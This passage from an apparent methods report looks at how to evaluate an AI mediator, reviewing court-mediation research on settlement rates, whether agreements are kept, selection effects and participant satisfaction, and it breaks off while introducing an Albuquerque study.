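Mediators tend to look more effective when the parties have volunteered. Before telephone mediation became compulsory in England and Wales, the courts service, HMCTS (2023), interviewed 32 people about whether they had accepted it and why. People who opted out often felt sure that they were right and wanted a judge to say so. Others had already made offers that they considered fair, or no longer trusted the other side. Those who stayed in often wanted a quick end to the dispute or dreaded going to court. The service's mediators said that success depended on both sides being willing to compromise.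 An evaluator can adjust for the size of a claim but not for this willingness, because court files don't record it.

Referral can also make mediation look worse than it is, because judges may send mediators the cases that nobody else has managed to settle. According to the Resolution Systems Institute, Dwyan (2003) compared mediated and unmediated cases among 4,760 lawsuits in Lake County, Indiana. In one courtroom, the typical mediated case took more than twice as long to finish as the typical unmediated one. Once Dwyan removed uncontested and easily settled cases, the mediated ones finished four months sooner. Neither comparison is reliable, because the first sets hard cases against easy ones and the second excludes many of the cases that did well without a mediator.

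Selection is not always a serious problem. Wissler's *Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court* found that mediated and tried disputes differed in only a few respects in the four courts it covered. Wissler's later review, *The Effectiveness of Court-Connected Dispute Resolution in Civil Cases* (2004), covers studies that compared volunteers with people a court had ordered to attend. The two small-claims studies found that both groups settled equally often. In larger civil cases, two studies found no difference and two found that volunteers settled more often.

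The review also gives some idea of what to record about each dispute. In three of four small-claims studies, cases were more likely to settle if the defendant admitted owing something. In larger cases, settlement was more likely if the two sides started closer together. The parties' hostility to each other made no difference in any of the six studies that measured it. If these findings hold for the plumber's case, an evaluator should care more about whether the homeowner accepts that she owes him anything than about how angry she is. Edwards (2013) found that a case's chance of settling also depended partly on how often the attorneys settled their other cases, and that sessions that were hard to schedule were more likely to fail.

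### What the comparisons found

One of the earliest large evaluations of mediation reported a high agreement rate but had no real test of whether mediation produced it. In the late 1970s, the US Department of Justice funded Neighborhood Justice Centers in Atlanta, Kansas City and Los Angeles, where volunteers mediated disputes referred by police, court clerks and judges. According to the Resolution Systems Institute's summary of Cook, Roehl and Sheppard (1980), 35% of referred cases went to mediation and 82% of those ended in agreement. The summary also gives an agreement rate of 45% for all referrals, which presumably includes disputes that people resolved without a session, since 82% of 35% is only 29%. The evaluators compared some referred cases with others that stayed in court, and the mediated ones ended faster. But the summary doesn't give the share of cases that settled among those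 that stayed in court, so we can't tell from the 82% whether the centres produced agreements that would not have happened otherwise.

Wissler's 2004 review covers ten studies of small-claims mediation and 27 of mediation in larger civil cases. Settlement rates were mostly between 47% and 78% in small claims and between 27% and 63% in the larger cases, with outliers as low as 13% and as high as 95%. An AI mediator that settled 60% of its cases could therefore look excellent or mediocre, depending on the court.

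Seven of the small-claims studies compared mediated cases with cases that went to trial. The trial cases had not settled, so the comparison can't show whether mediation led to more settlements. Eight studies of larger cases had a more useful comparison. Half found somewhat more settlements, or fewer trials and judgments, among cases referred to mediation, and half found no difference.

Four of the eight studies found a benefit from mediation, but the studies were not equally good. Only half of them assigned cases to mediation or no mediation purely at random, which is the best protection against selection effects. Three of the four purely randomized studies found a benefit, compared with one of the other four. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because some studies did not test whether their differences could be due to chance.

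Several of the results come from Kakalik and colleagues' (1996) study of federal courts for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Of the three mediation programmes that Wissler could compare with unmediated cases, two had somewhat better settlement results and one had no effect. (She left out a fourth because its mediated cases were more complex and harder to settle.) Only one of the three closed cases faster, and none changed the hours lawyers worked or the cost of litigation. One would expect no savings if most of these cases would have settled anyway, since replacing one settlement with another doesn't save much.

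The Department of Justice Canada's *The Effectiveness of Using Mediation in Selected Civil Law Disputes* pools the results of many studies in a meta-analysis. It converts each result to an *effect size*, a number on a common scale. Zero means mediation made no difference, and a positive number means mediated cases did better. Across 20 studies, the average effect on settlement was +0.11.

The appendix lists the effect sizes without their scale. If they are correlations, +0.11 is equivalent to a modest rise in the settlement rate, from about 45% to 56%. If they are differences measured in standard deviations, the rise is only about half as large.

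The ten randomised studies averaged +0.12, so selection effects probably don't explain the result. But comparisons with litigated cases that were eligible for mediation averaged only +0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Voluntary mediation averaged +0.14 and court-ordered mediation +0.08, as one would expect if volunteers are easier to help.

Two other evaluations avoided a common mistake by comparing all eligible cases, whether or not they reached a mediator. In North Carolina, Clarke, Valente and Mace (1992) compared minor criminal cases in three counties that had mediation programmes with similar cases in three that did not. The trial rate fell in one of the programme counties and did not change in the other two. Results were better in California, where Anderson and Pi (2004) found that trial rates in San Diego and Los Angeles were 24% to 30% lower among cases in the mediation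 programmes. They estimated that extending the programme to all eligible cases could save 479 days of judges' time a year in San Diego, but only three days in Sonoma.

A reasonable estimate is that a court programme adds between zero and ten settlements per 100 cases. An AI mediator that added five would be doing about as well as many human programmes, although five would look small beside the settlement rates of 70% or 80% in their annual reports.

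### England's compulsory scheme

In 2024, England and Wales began to require mediation in most small money claims. Since the parties no longer choose whether to attend, comparing settlement rates before and after the change is a rough test of how much self-selection had inflated the earlier rate.

The figures for 2022 come from the Ministry of Justice's *Government Response to consultation document* (2023). Those for the compulsory scheme come from a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Mediation* (2026).

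| | Voluntary, 2022 | Compulsory, August 2024 to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Referred | 42,000 | 81,206 |
| Mediated | 20,000 | 56,268 |
| Settled | 11,000 | 19,536 |
| Settled, out of those mediated | 52.5% | 35% |
| Settled, out of those referred | About 25% | 24% |

When mediation became compulsory, the service settled nearly twice as many disputes, and the share of referrals that settled barely changed. The usual rate, which is the share of mediation sessions that end in settlement, fell sharply because many more unwilling parties attended and then declined to settle. Under the voluntary scheme, most of these parties had dropped out before the session.

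The Ministry of Justice had predicted a fall to 35%, based partly on a compulsory scheme in Ontario where 40% of cases settled. Ontario's figure included settlements up to seven days after the session, so it was not quite the same measure. Selection is the most likely reason for most of the fall, but perhaps not all. The rate had already fallen from 61% in 2019 to 55% in 2021, while mediation was still voluntary, and the service then had to recruit and train many new mediators.

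These figures can't show how many of the 19,536 disputes would have settled before a hearing without the scheme. *Compulsory small claims mediation update* (Fuller, Allchorne and colleagues, April 2026) says that lawyers who had been sceptical of compulsory mediation were perhaps too cautious. That is useful as professional opinion, but lawyers can't see what would have happened to the settled claims otherwise.

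The minister promised a formal evaluation for the summer of 2026. A rule that covers everyone leaves evaluators with no comparison group. In 2021, HMCTS began to enrol people in mediation unless they opted out. It made the change for all online claims over £500 at once, so its researchers had to compare claims from the weeks before and after. Referrals rose from 17% to 21% of claims. But they also rose, from 12% to 14%, among claims under £500, where the opt-out rule already applied. HMCTS had rewritten its explanation of mediation at the same time, which may account for part of both increases.

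### What settlement rates are good for

People who run courts have good reason to value settlements even if the disputants never speak again. According to the Ministry of Justice, small claims were taking an average of 52.6 weeks to reach a hearing, and each day of hearings cost £2,326. Many of these claims are about parking penalties or unpaid invoices. The parties may have no relationship to repair, and most would rather have a tolerable outcome soon than wait a year for a perfect one. Some of the people HMCTS interviewed also valued sessions that ended without a settlement, because they left with fewer points in dispute.

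Mediation can pay for itself at quite low settlement rates. The Ministry put the cost of a session to a business at £54 and the saving from avoiding a hearing at £1,214, so a business saves money if one session in 22 prevents a hearing. The courts service needs 25.4% of mediations to settle before its savings exceed its costs, and 35% is well above that threshold. An evaluator who used the 24% of referrals instead would wrongly conclude that the scheme loses money. Most of the service's extra running cost is salaries, so an AI mediator that was cheap to run could break even at a much lower rate.

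This is a good argument for cheap mediation, but it depends on what would have happened without a mediator. The Ministry assumed that if 35% of mediations settled, there would be 35% fewer hearings. That is true only if the disputes that settle would otherwise have gone to a hearing as often as the rest. If mediation mostly settles the easy disputes, the savings will be smaller. RAND's finding that mediation left legal costs unchanged is a reason to check the Ministry's assumption.

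Settlement rates are also useful for monitoring. If an AI mediator takes the same kinds of dispute every month and the operator counts settlements the same way, a sudden drop in the rate after a software update is a clear warning.

Settlement rates can be used to compare mediators directly if disputes are assigned at random. Edwards found that the choice of mediator made a highly significant difference to whether a case settled. When the parties choose, some of that difference may come from cooperative people picking the same mediators. But if a court randomly assigns disputes to an AI or a human mediator, about the same share of each group would have settled anyway. The difference between the two settlement rates, calculated over all assigned disputes, is then a fair estimate of how many more agreements one produces than the other.

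## Checking whether agreements are kept

A settlement does the plumber little good if the homeowner never pays him the $600. Finding out whether she paid is harder than counting signed agreements, because both of them have left the mediation and may not want to talk about it.

### Where a broken agreement shows up

Payment is the most direct evidence that someone kept an agreement to pay. When money passes through a court office, or through the platform that hosts an AI mediator, an evaluator can see the date and amount of every instalment without asking anyone. Most small debts aren't paid that way, and the four Boston-area courts that Wissler studied kept no record of whether people paid. A payment log also can't show whether a plumber came back to redo a joint, or whether it still leaks.

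Court files are easy to search, and they cover people who don't answer follow-up calls. In *What Difference Does ADR Make?*, Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter searched them for requests to garnish wages, evict a tenant or reopen a case. But a plumber who is still owed $150 may decide that another morning in court isn't worth it, and his case will then look like a success. The files are even less useful when an AI mediator handles a dispute before anyone has sued, because there is no case to return to.

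Court files can also overstate failure. The Maryland researchers counted appeals, motions for a new hearing and liens (claims registered against a debtor's property) along with attempts to collect. Someone who has settled usually has no verdict to appeal and no judgment to register, so this measure gives settlements an advantage over trials. An evaluator should separate filings about non-payment from filings that challenge the judge's decision.

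Interviews can fill many of these gaps if the evaluator asks both sides. In Maryland, people rated their own follow-through at 4.66 out of 5 on average and the other side's at 3.66, according to the Administrative Office of the Courts' *Impact of Alternative Dispute Resolution on Responsibility, Empowerment, Resolution, and Satisfaction* (2016). Bias doesn't explain all of that difference, since a plaintiff who only has to wait for a cheque can truthfully give himself full marks.

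People disagree much less about plain facts. McEwen and Maiman (1984), in *Mediation in Small Claims Court*, asked plaintiffs and defendants in Maine whether the defendant had paid all, some or none of the debt. The two sides gave the same answer in 91% of 242 cases, and most mismatches arose because the interviews took place at different times. It is therefore better to ask "How much have you received, and when?" than "How well did they keep their word?"

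Participants can be hard to reach. The Maryland callers tried each participant up to five times and reached 166 of 402. In Maine, the researchers interviewed 88% of the defendants who had no instalments to pay, but only 63% of those who did. Debtors who have stopped paying have good reason to ignore the phone, so an evaluator who counts only those who answer will probably overestimate compliance.

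The two sides can quarrel again even after full payment. The Maryland interviewers asked whether any new problem had come up with the other person, and 20 of 162 people (12%) said yes. This question is most informative when the two sides still have to deal with each other, as neighbours do. A year without trouble shows very little if the homeowner has hired another plumber.

### Debts due on Friday and duties that run for years

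Suppose the homeowner has paid her first $300 on time and the other $300 isn't due for another month. An evaluator who asks now whether she has paid in full will record partial compliance, although she hasn't missed a payment. It is better to divide the amount she has paid by the amount due so far. She then scores 100%, and a homeowner who had paid only $150 of the first $300 would score 50%.

In Maine, 87% of defendants who settled without instalments had paid in full by the last interview. Among those with instalments, 31% had paid in full, 53% had paid part and 16% had paid nothing. Some of the remaining payments weren't due yet, but McEwen and Maiman doubted that this fully explained the difference, because later instalments depend on the debtor's goodwill, memory and solvency weeks or months after the hearing. Still, defendants with a payment schedule were more likely to pay at least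 something than otherwise similar defendants with no payment arrangement.

When Maine settlements called for immediate payment, 98% of defendants paid in full. That is good for plaintiffs, but it isn't evidence that agreements last, because an agreement both sides have carried out before leaving the building can hardly break down later. An evaluator should report these cases separately.

Parenting schedules and ceasefires have no completion date, so the evaluator has to check them repeatedly and report how many still hold each time, say after three months, one year and three years. Ongoing duties are also often vaguer than one-off ones. McEwen and Maiman contrast a promise to pay $100 within two weeks with a promise never to insult a neighbour again, which the offender can always claim to have kept by saying the remark wasn't an insult. It helps to ask both sides on the day they sign what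 would count as breaking the agreement.

An AI mediator's operator could do much of this checking cheaply by messaging both sides on every due date. The messages would also remind people to pay, which would probably raise compliance. People in the comparison group should get the same messages, or the evaluator will credit the mediator with the effect of the reminders.

Compliance rates need a comparison group as much as settlement rates do. Meierding (1993), in *Does Mediation Work?*, followed up private divorce mediations at a centre in Ventura, California. Almost 90% of the couples who had agreed on every issue had no further court action. But many couples who choose private mediation and settle everything might have stayed out of court anyway.

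### Who paid in Maine

The best-known evidence that people keep mediated agreements comes from Maine. In *Small Claims Mediation in Maine* (1981), McEwen and Maiman compared three courts that offered mediation with three that didn't. Their 1984 article examined payment more closely. The claims were for $800 or less. The researchers interviewed people four to eight weeks after their court date. If the defendant hadn't yet paid in full, they tried to telephone the plaintiff six to eighteen months after the case. In 316 cases the defendant had either agreed to do something, usually pay, or been ordered to by a judge.

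| How the case ended | Cases | Paid in full by first interview | Paid in full by follow-up | Paid nothing by follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement in mediation | 114 | 72.8% | 80.7% | 7.0% |
| Agreement the two sides negotiated alone | 29 | 37.9% | 48.3% | 13.8% |
| Judgment after failed mediation | 36 | 55.6% | 61.1% | 25.0% |
| Judgment without mediation | 137 | 35.0% | 44.5% | 35.0% |

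Defendants were nearly twice as likely to pay in full after a mediated agreement as after a judgment without mediation. This difference may be a selection effect, because people who agree to pay may be more willing to do so than people who refuse and lose at trial.

One check is to include the failed mediations. Of the 150 defendants who went through mediation and ended up owing something, whether by agreement or by judgment, 114 (76%) paid in full, still far above 44.5%. Businesses paid more reliably than individuals and were more common among the mediated cases, so the two groups should also be compared separately. Among business defendants, 83% of those who tried mediation, successfully or not, paid in full, compared with 59% of those who went straight to trial. For individuals, the figures were 68% and 36%, so the larger share of businesses doesn't explain the gap.

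Whether people had chosen mediation also made little difference. Among those who reached agreement, 82% of the people who had chosen mediation paid in full, compared with 78% of those who felt the judge had given them no choice. In many other cases no mediator was free that day, so the two sides went to trial whatever they preferred. Comparing mediated cases with these was much better than comparing volunteers with people who had refused, although the assignment wasn't random.

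The size of the gap is still a misleading measure of durability, because many defendants who settled paid at once. Immediate payment was part of 35% of the mediated and negotiated settlements but only 9% of the judgments. Defendants paid in full after 74% of all settlements and 48% of all judgments, a gap of 26 points. Among cases without immediate payment, where defendants had to pay later, the figures were 61% and 44%, which narrows the gap by about a third.

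Mediated settlements were also smaller, averaging 55% of the original claim compared with 80% for judgments. Multiplying these averages by the rates of full payment suggests, very roughly, that plaintiffs received 44% of their claims after mediation and 38% after judgment. This leaves out partial payments, which were more common after judgments. So plaintiffs in Maine who mediated were much more likely to be paid everything they were owed, but may not have received much more money. Evaluators should record the dollars received as well as the share of agreements kept.

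McEwen and Maiman thought consent itself was part of the explanation, because people feel bound by a commitment they could have refused to make. After they adjusted for the size of the debt, the payment arrangements and the defendant's income, defendants who had settled were still more likely to pay at least something. But among those who paid something, settling had no significant effect on whether they paid in full.

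The most reliable agreements put duties on both sides. In 14 of the Maine cases the plaintiff also had to do something for the defendant, and all 14 defendants paid in full. The numbers are small, but the result makes sense. For example, a homeowner loses her best excuse for not paying a plumber once he has redone the faulty joint.

### Debts the defendant already admitted

Neil Vidmar, who studied a small-claims court in Ontario, suggested a different explanation. If a plaintiff claims $750 and the defendant admits owing $500, they are arguing about only $250, and the defendant may have always meant to pay the $500. Vidmar called this admitted liability in *The Small Claims Court*. In Ontario, mediation settled 74% of the cases in which the defendant admitted part of the debt, compared with 51% of those in which the defendant denied owing anything. If mediators see more defendants who already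 accept that they owe money, mediated agreements will be paid more often even if the mediators contribute nothing.

McEwen and Maiman (1986), in *The Relative Significance of Disputing Forum and Dispute Characteristics for Outcome*, replied by dividing Vidmar's cases according to what the defendant had admitted. Among defendants who had admitted part of the debt, 93% paid something after mediation and 84% after a trial. Among those who had denied everything, 100% paid something after mediation and 48% after a trial. They concluded that mediation made the most difference when the defendant had admitted no debt beforehand.

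That is a reasonable answer to the simplest version of Vidmar's argument, but only eight of the mediated defendants had come to court denying that they owed anything. Those eight also changed their minds and agreed to pay, whereas the defendants who lost at trial may have gone on believing that they owed nothing. The mediator may have persuaded the eight, or they may have been easier to persuade in the first place.

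McEwen and Maiman had stronger evidence on the related question of whether plaintiffs had to take further legal action to get their money. They followed up a new sample from five Maine courts about 18 months after the court date. Of the defendants who paid anything, 84% did so voluntarily after mediation, compared with 51% after a judgment. In Vidmar's data, admitting part of the debt had no effect on whether people paid voluntarily. The distinction between voluntary and forced payment is useful for any evaluator, because a plaintiff who gets $600 only after going back to court for an order against the homeowner's wages has a poorer result than one who gets a cheque in the post.

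Vidmar wrote in his 1987 answer, *Assessing the Effects of Case Characteristics and Settlement Forum on Dispute Outcomes*, that neither the Maine nor the Ontario data could settle why people complied more after mediation. He also reported that his team had watched 204 mediation hearings, where mediators dropped "subtle and not-so-subtle hints" that defendants should pay and might face sanctions if they didn't. In 73 trials, the team saw judges decide who owed what but heard no discussion of payment.

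So the higher payment rate might come from consent, from a debt the defendant already accepted, from pressure, or just from somebody asking "When can you pay?", which a judge could also ask. If an AI mediator gets better compliance than a court because it sets up a payment plan and the court doesn't, the simplest improvement might be to give people who lose at trial the same payment plan.

### Wissler's test in Boston

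Wissler could test Vidmar's explanation because she asked defendants what they had admitted owing before they came to court. She interviewed 281 people from 221 cases, six to twelve weeks after their court date. Defendants who had admitted part of the debt were no more likely to pay, and felt no more obliged to pay, than those who had denied it.

That counts against Vidmar, but Wissler didn't find McEwen and Maiman's large gap either.

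| How the case ended | Cases | Paid in full | Paid part | Paid nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement in mediation | 56 | 62% | 20% | 18% |
| Judgment after failed mediation | 38 | 71% | 8% | 21% |
| Judgment without mediation | 55 | 60% | 9% | 31% |

The differences could easily be due to chance. The proportion of defendants who paid nothing looks somewhat lower after mediation than after judgment, and this measure deserves attention because 38% of the mediated agreements included a payment schedule, compared with 8% of the judgments. The interviews took place after only six to twelve weeks, so some mediated defendants who were paying on time would have counted as having paid only part.

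Uneven response rates may also have made the trials look better than they were. Wissler's team interviewed at least 60% of the people who had tried mediation. Of those who had gone straight to trial, they interviewed 36% in two courts and 16% in the other two. If defendants who paid were more willing to talk, the reported payment rate after trial is too high. Wissler replies that unpaid plaintiffs would also have been keen to talk, in order to complain, and that payment was just as high after failed mediations, where the response rate was good. This reply is sensible, although there were only 38 failed mediations.

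The small-claims studies make it likely that people comply at least as well with mediated agreements as with judgments, and sometimes much better. They don't provide a standard compliance rate for judging an AI mediator. Charkoudian and colleagues cite earlier research in which compliance with mediated agreements ranged from 59% to 93%, and the rate depends on how soon the money is due and whom the researchers manage to reach. Compliance is still worth measuring, because Wissler found that the share of the money plaintiffs had received was strongly correlated (0.77) with whether they felt the dispute was really over.

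### Days without a mediator in Maryland

The Maryland researchers used a better comparison group than people who had turned mediation down. In Baltimore, the court suspended mediation on Wednesday afternoons, when the cases were no different from those on other afternoons. The researchers recruited people whose cases the clerks would normally have sent to a mediator. In Montgomery County, the court suspended mediation for all small-claims sessions in October 2013 and about half of them in the next two months. There, the researchers read the files in advance and picked cases that met the judges' usual criteria for referral.

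The study covered 96 cases with mediation or a settlement conference and 101 without. Most of the 96 were mediations, so "mediation" here covers both. The two sides reached agreement in 53% of the mediated cases and, on their own, in 16% of the others. The researchers then used court files to estimate how likely cases were to return to court within a year, adjusting for factors such as poverty, the type of case and the length of the conflict. They estimated a 21% chance for cases that ended in a mediated agreement and 42% for all other cases, according to the Administrative Office of the Courts.

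The 42% group combines cases that never had a mediator with the 45 cases in which people tried mediation but didn't reach a full agreement. The other group contains only mediations that ended in full agreement, so the comparison doesn't show that mediation halves the number of cases that come back.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. It holds the 21% and 42% fixed and varies the rate at which unsuccessful mediations came back. The rate for cases without a mediator then has to change too, so that the two rates still average 42%.

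| If unsuccessful mediations returned at | All mediated cases returned at | Cases without a mediator returned at |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 47% |
| 42% | 31% | 42% |
| 60% | 39% | 34% |

In the first line, mediation prevents nearly half of the returns, while in the last, cases that went to a mediator came back slightly more often than those that didn't. The published 21% and 42% are consistent with either result. The researchers compared the unsuccessful mediations with the cases that had neither a mediator nor an agreement, and saw some sign that the unsuccessful mediations came back less often, but they judged this too inconsistent to report as a finding. If the unsuccessful mediations did come back less often, the first two lines are closer to the truth.

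The mediated group contains only people who accepted mediation, and the researchers couldn't tell who in the other group would have refused it. So even the middle column doesn't measure the effect of *offering* mediation. To measure that, the researchers would have had to follow everyone who received an offer, including those who refused.

The two groups differed in other ways too. About 17% of people in the mediated group lived below the poverty line, compared with 32% in the other group, and a debtor with no money will default on any agreement. People in the group without mediators felt more strongly that the other side needed to learn they were wrong (4.25 out of 5, against 3.86) and felt less able to talk to them about their concerns (2.84 against 3.16). They also wanted a good relationship slightly more, so they weren't simply more hostile. The researchers adjusted for poverty and several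 attitudes, which makes the comparison fairer. But more of the cases without mediators came from Baltimore, and the factors listed for the model of returns to court don't include the courthouse.

The follow-up interviews also gave mixed results. Three to six months later, people who had been through mediation were more satisfied with the outcome and more likely to say it was working for them. They also reported a better relationship with the other side. But the researchers found no significant difference on a measure that combined new problems with how well the other side had followed through. That analysis included only 111 people, so it could have missed a real difference.

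The Maryland study is still a good model for courts that won't agree to random assignment. An operator could switch an AI mediator off on some days chosen in advance, and follow every eligible case for a year, whether the mediator was on or off that day. The evaluator should then compare all the cases from the "on" days with all the cases from the "off" days, and put the comparison between agreements and all other outcomes in a footnote.

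### Land disputes in Liberia

Random assignment avoids most of these difficulties, and a few researchers have combined it with years of follow-up. Blattman, Hartman and Blair, in *How to Promote Order and Property Rights under Weak Rule of Law?* (2014), studied a campaign to teach dispute-resolution skills in rural Liberia, where quarrels over land are common and can turn violent. The campaign trained about 15% of the adults in 86 towns chosen at random from 246. A year later, people in those towns had resolved more of their land disputes, and there was less violence.

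Those towns also had more extrajudicial punishment, and possibly more non-violent disagreement. An evaluator who looked only at whether disputes ended would have missed the punishments. Any increase in disagreement is harder to judge, because people who expect an argument to stay peaceful may be more willing to start one.

*Engineering Informal Institutions* (2021) reports a follow-up after three years, which found that the fall in violent disputes had lasted. But residents with political connections felt more secure in their property, while those with fewer connections felt less secure. This difference is a reason to report the results for weaker parties separately.

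The campaign trained residents rather than supplying mediators, so its results don't predict how well an AI mediator's agreements would last. Its method of measurement is still useful, because the researchers looked at disputes and violence across whole towns, including among people who had never attended the training. An evaluator of an AI mediator in a housing estate or a large workplace could similarly count all the conflicts there, instead of following only the signed agreements.

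### Custody arrangements twelve years later

The longest follow-up is of separated families who were fighting over custody. The psychologist Robert Emery and colleagues randomly assigned them to mediate or go to court, followed up 12 years later, and published the results in *Child custody mediation and litigation* (2001). Even with random assignment, they had to worry about the families they could no longer find.

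Among the families who mediated, the parent who lived apart from the children kept in closer contact with them, was more involved in several areas of their lives, and had more influence over their upbringing. The researchers found no associated increase in conflict, even though separated parents might argue more when both are so involved.

The parents who mediated also changed their children's living arrangements more often over the years than the parents who went to court. If durability meant keeping to the original terms, the mediated agreements would count as less durable. Emery and colleagues read most of the changes as signs of cooperation and flexibility. The other results support this reading, since parents whose arrangements were collapsing would probably have had more conflict or less contact.

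### When a changed agreement is a failure

A parenting schedule that suits a three-year-old won't suit a teenager, so never changing it may be a sign that the parents can't talk to each other. A change to a debt agreement is more often a bad sign, because it usually means the creditor gets less money or gets it later. In both cases the evaluator has to find out how the change came about.

| What happened | What a simple check would record | What it probably was |
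|---|---|---|
| The homeowner asks for two more weeks, the plumber agrees, and she pays | Late payment | Adjustment |
| The homeowner stops paying, and the plumber accepts half of what is left because he is tired of chasing her | New agreement, debt settled | Failure |
| Parents swap weekends when their daughter joins a football team | Breach of the schedule | Adjustment |
| Parents jointly ask the court to record a new schedule | Return to court | Adjustment |
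| A father stops visiting and the mother lets it go | Nothing | Failure |

Both sides agreed to the plumber's second deal, but consent alone doesn't make a change healthy. The plumber agreed because the homeowner had already broken her promise and he had no cheap way to enforce it. An evaluator can usually tell whether a change was healthy by asking each side separately who wanted it, whether anyone had already missed a payment or a visit, and whether they could have insisted on the original terms. If one side calls the change sensible and the other says there was no choice, the evaluator should record the disagreement rather than average the two accounts.

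It is harder to count how many agreements are kept when an AI mediator stays available after the signing. If the homeowner can reopen the conversation from her phone when she loses a week's work, more agreements will be changed, but fewer debtors may default without saying anything. An evaluator who treated every change as a breach would penalize the mediator for what may be its most useful feature. But debtors can also wear down a creditor by reopening a deal repeatedly, so the evaluator should check how much of the original $600 the plumber finally received.

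## Asking participants about satisfaction, fairness and pressure

Payment records and court files take months to build up, so most evaluators of mediation start with a questionnaire. The answers are usually very positive. Resolution Systems Institute's *Small Claims* reports that 91% of the people surveyed about small-claims mediation in San Mateo, California, called it a positive experience, although only 48% had settled. Even if everyone who settled called it positive, at least eight in ten of the others must have done so too. When nearly everyone gives the same answer to a question, it is little help in choosing between mediators.

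### Why the scores are high

One reason is relief, because people who fill in a form as they leave the courthouse have just got through a tense hour with someone they may dislike, and some have also ended a dispute that had worried them for months.

Most participants also have nothing to compare mediation with. A homeowner who gives the mediator five out of five has probably never been to a trial, so she can't know whether she would have preferred one. Studies that also question people who went to court find a smaller advantage for mediation than the raw scores suggest. In McEwen and Maiman's Maine study, 67% of people who mediated were mostly or completely satisfied, compared with 54% of those who had a trial. In a study of four American court programmes summarised by Resolution Systems Institute, 73% of those who mediated thought the process was fair, compared with 55% of those who went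 to court. In the Department of Justice Canada's meta-analysis, the average effect on satisfaction was +0.13 for the process and +0.10 for the outcome.

Even these comparisons are slightly biased toward mediation, because a judge often has to disappoint somebody. Still, Resolution Systems Institute describes one study in which mediation was associated with higher satisfaction in civil cases but lower satisfaction in family cases.

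The third reason is that unhappy people may not answer. The San Mateo court mailed 600 questionnaires about mediation and its other alternatives to trial, and got 208 back. Resolution Systems Institute reports that whether people reached an agreement in a Pennsylvania custody programme significantly affected how satisfied they were. If people who settle are also more likely to reply, the average satisfaction score will be higher than it would be if everyone replied.

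Suppose 100 people use an AI mediator. Half of them settle, and 90% of those are satisfied. Of the half who don't settle, 50% are satisfied, so 70% of all users are satisfied. If 60% of those who settled answer the survey but only 20% of the others do, the reported satisfaction rate is 80%. If the survey appears only after someone clicks "accept", the reported rate is 90%.

### Process, outcome, mediator and court

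A single question about satisfaction mixes several things. The homeowner might think the session was well run and the mediator kind, resent paying $600, and be furious with the court for costing her a day's wages. An evaluator should ask separately about the process, the outcome, the mediator and the court (or the platform).

Participants' answers can differ a lot depending on the question, so an operator could choose which figure to publicise. According to Resolution Systems Institute, Maiman (1997) surveyed people leaving mediation in Massachusetts. In the district court programmes, 92% to 100% were satisfied with the fairness of the process and 70% to 80% with the outcome, but only 40% thought mediation had improved their relationship with the other side.

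Goerdt (1992) compared mediation with trial in three cities. In Washington, people who mediated were happier with both the process and the outcome. In Portland, they were happier with the outcome only. In Des Moines, they were equally happy with the outcome but less happy with the process, which may be because the programme there had started with four retired businessmen who received no training. Across all three cities, Goerdt surveyed only 45 people who had gone to trial, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

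Parties can also think a process is fair without being satisfied with it. In Wissler's study of larger civil cases in Ohio, 72% of the parties thought the process was fair, but only about half were satisfied with it, according to Resolution Systems Institute. Lawyers may judge an outcome differently from their clients. In another programme, 63% of parties were satisfied with the settlement but only 29% of lawyers were. The lawyers may have had a better idea of what the cases were worth. But Resolution Systems Institute also reports that only 31 of 86 parties and 325 of 1,251 lawyers responded, so differences in who replied may explain part of the gap.

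Simulations can blur the same distinctions. Chen and colleagues told their simulated disputants to report high satisfaction if they had clearly expressed their position and both the other side and the mediator had responded positively. The disputants also saw the final proposal, but this instruction defined satisfaction by how the conversation went. A simulated plumber who followed it could therefore report high satisfaction with a deal that paid him nothing.

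### What makes people feel fairly treated

Researchers use the term *procedural justice* for people's sense that a process was fair, whatever the outcome. Welsh (2001), in *Making Deals in Court-Connected Mediation*, summarises what disputants want: to tell their story in their own way, to feel that the mediator has considered it, and to have a mediator who tries to be fair and treats them with dignity and respect. Researchers often shorten this list to voice, neutrality and respect.

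Welsh gives two explanations of why people care about being heard. One is that speaking gives them a chance to influence the result. For example, a plumber won't get his money unless he persuades the homeowner, directly or through the mediator. The other is about status. A court-appointed mediator represents authority, so people the mediator ignores may conclude that society doesn't think much of them.

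If people mainly want influence, an AI mediator that visibly uses what they tell it could satisfy them as well as a human could. If they mainly want recognition from an authority, it might not, and some might take the offer of a chatbot as a sign that the court didn't think their case deserved a human.

Shapiro and Brett (1993), in *Comparing Three Processes Underlying Judgments of Procedural Justice*, studied 158 coal miners whose grievances had gone to either mediation or arbitration. Three things helped explain how fair the miners thought the procedure was: whether they could influence the result, whether they valued being heard for its own sake, and how the third party conducted the procedure. This held in both mediation and arbitration, and whether the miners won, lost or compromised, except that influence over the result didn't help explain the ratings of miners who won. The third party's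 conduct stood out as a key influence, which should interest developers of AI mediators because it is the part they control.

According to Welsh, people who think a process was fair are also more inclined to see the outcome as fair, comply with it and respect the institution behind it. Procedural justice is therefore worth measuring, but with caution, because if good treatment makes people more accepting of any outcome, it also makes them more accepting of bad ones. In mediated cases in Maine, people's views of how fair their result was depended less on how much of the claim the plaintiff got than they did in cases that went to trial.

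### What court mediation leaves out

Welsh wrote her article because she thought American courts were losing some of what makes mediation feel fair. In ordinary civil cases, lawyers did most of the talking while their clients sat by. Mediators got work because they were good at valuing cases, and they increasingly shortened or skipped the joint session to move people into separate caucuses. Few settlements were creative or involved anything but money.

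She concedes that research on bargaining supports these changes if the only goal is to close deals. She also accepts that several of them needn't make people feel unfairly treated. A lawyer can speak for a client, a mediator can eventually give an opinion, and a plain cash settlement can be fair. She doesn't include the loss of the joint session among the acceptable changes. In a caucus, the plumber can't see whether the homeowner ever heard his side, and neither can see how the mediator treats the other.

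England's telephone mediations have the same weakness, and so does any AI mediator that chats with each side privately. The AI could partly remedy this by showing the plumber its account of his position and letting him correct it before the homeowner sees it.

### Less money and no less satisfaction in Albuquerque

A study of a small-claims court in Albuquerque, New Mexico, provides evidence that participants can be satisfied with poor terms. LaFree and Rack's *The Effects of Participants' Ethnicity and Gender on Monetary Outcomes* compared trials with mediations in cases that began in 1990 and 1991. The mediators were volunteers who usually worked in pairs and had at least 40 hours of training. For each case, LaFree and Rack divided the sum the judge awarded or the two sides agreed on by the sum the plaintiff had claimed. "White" below means non-Hispanic white, and most of the minority participants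 were Hispanic.

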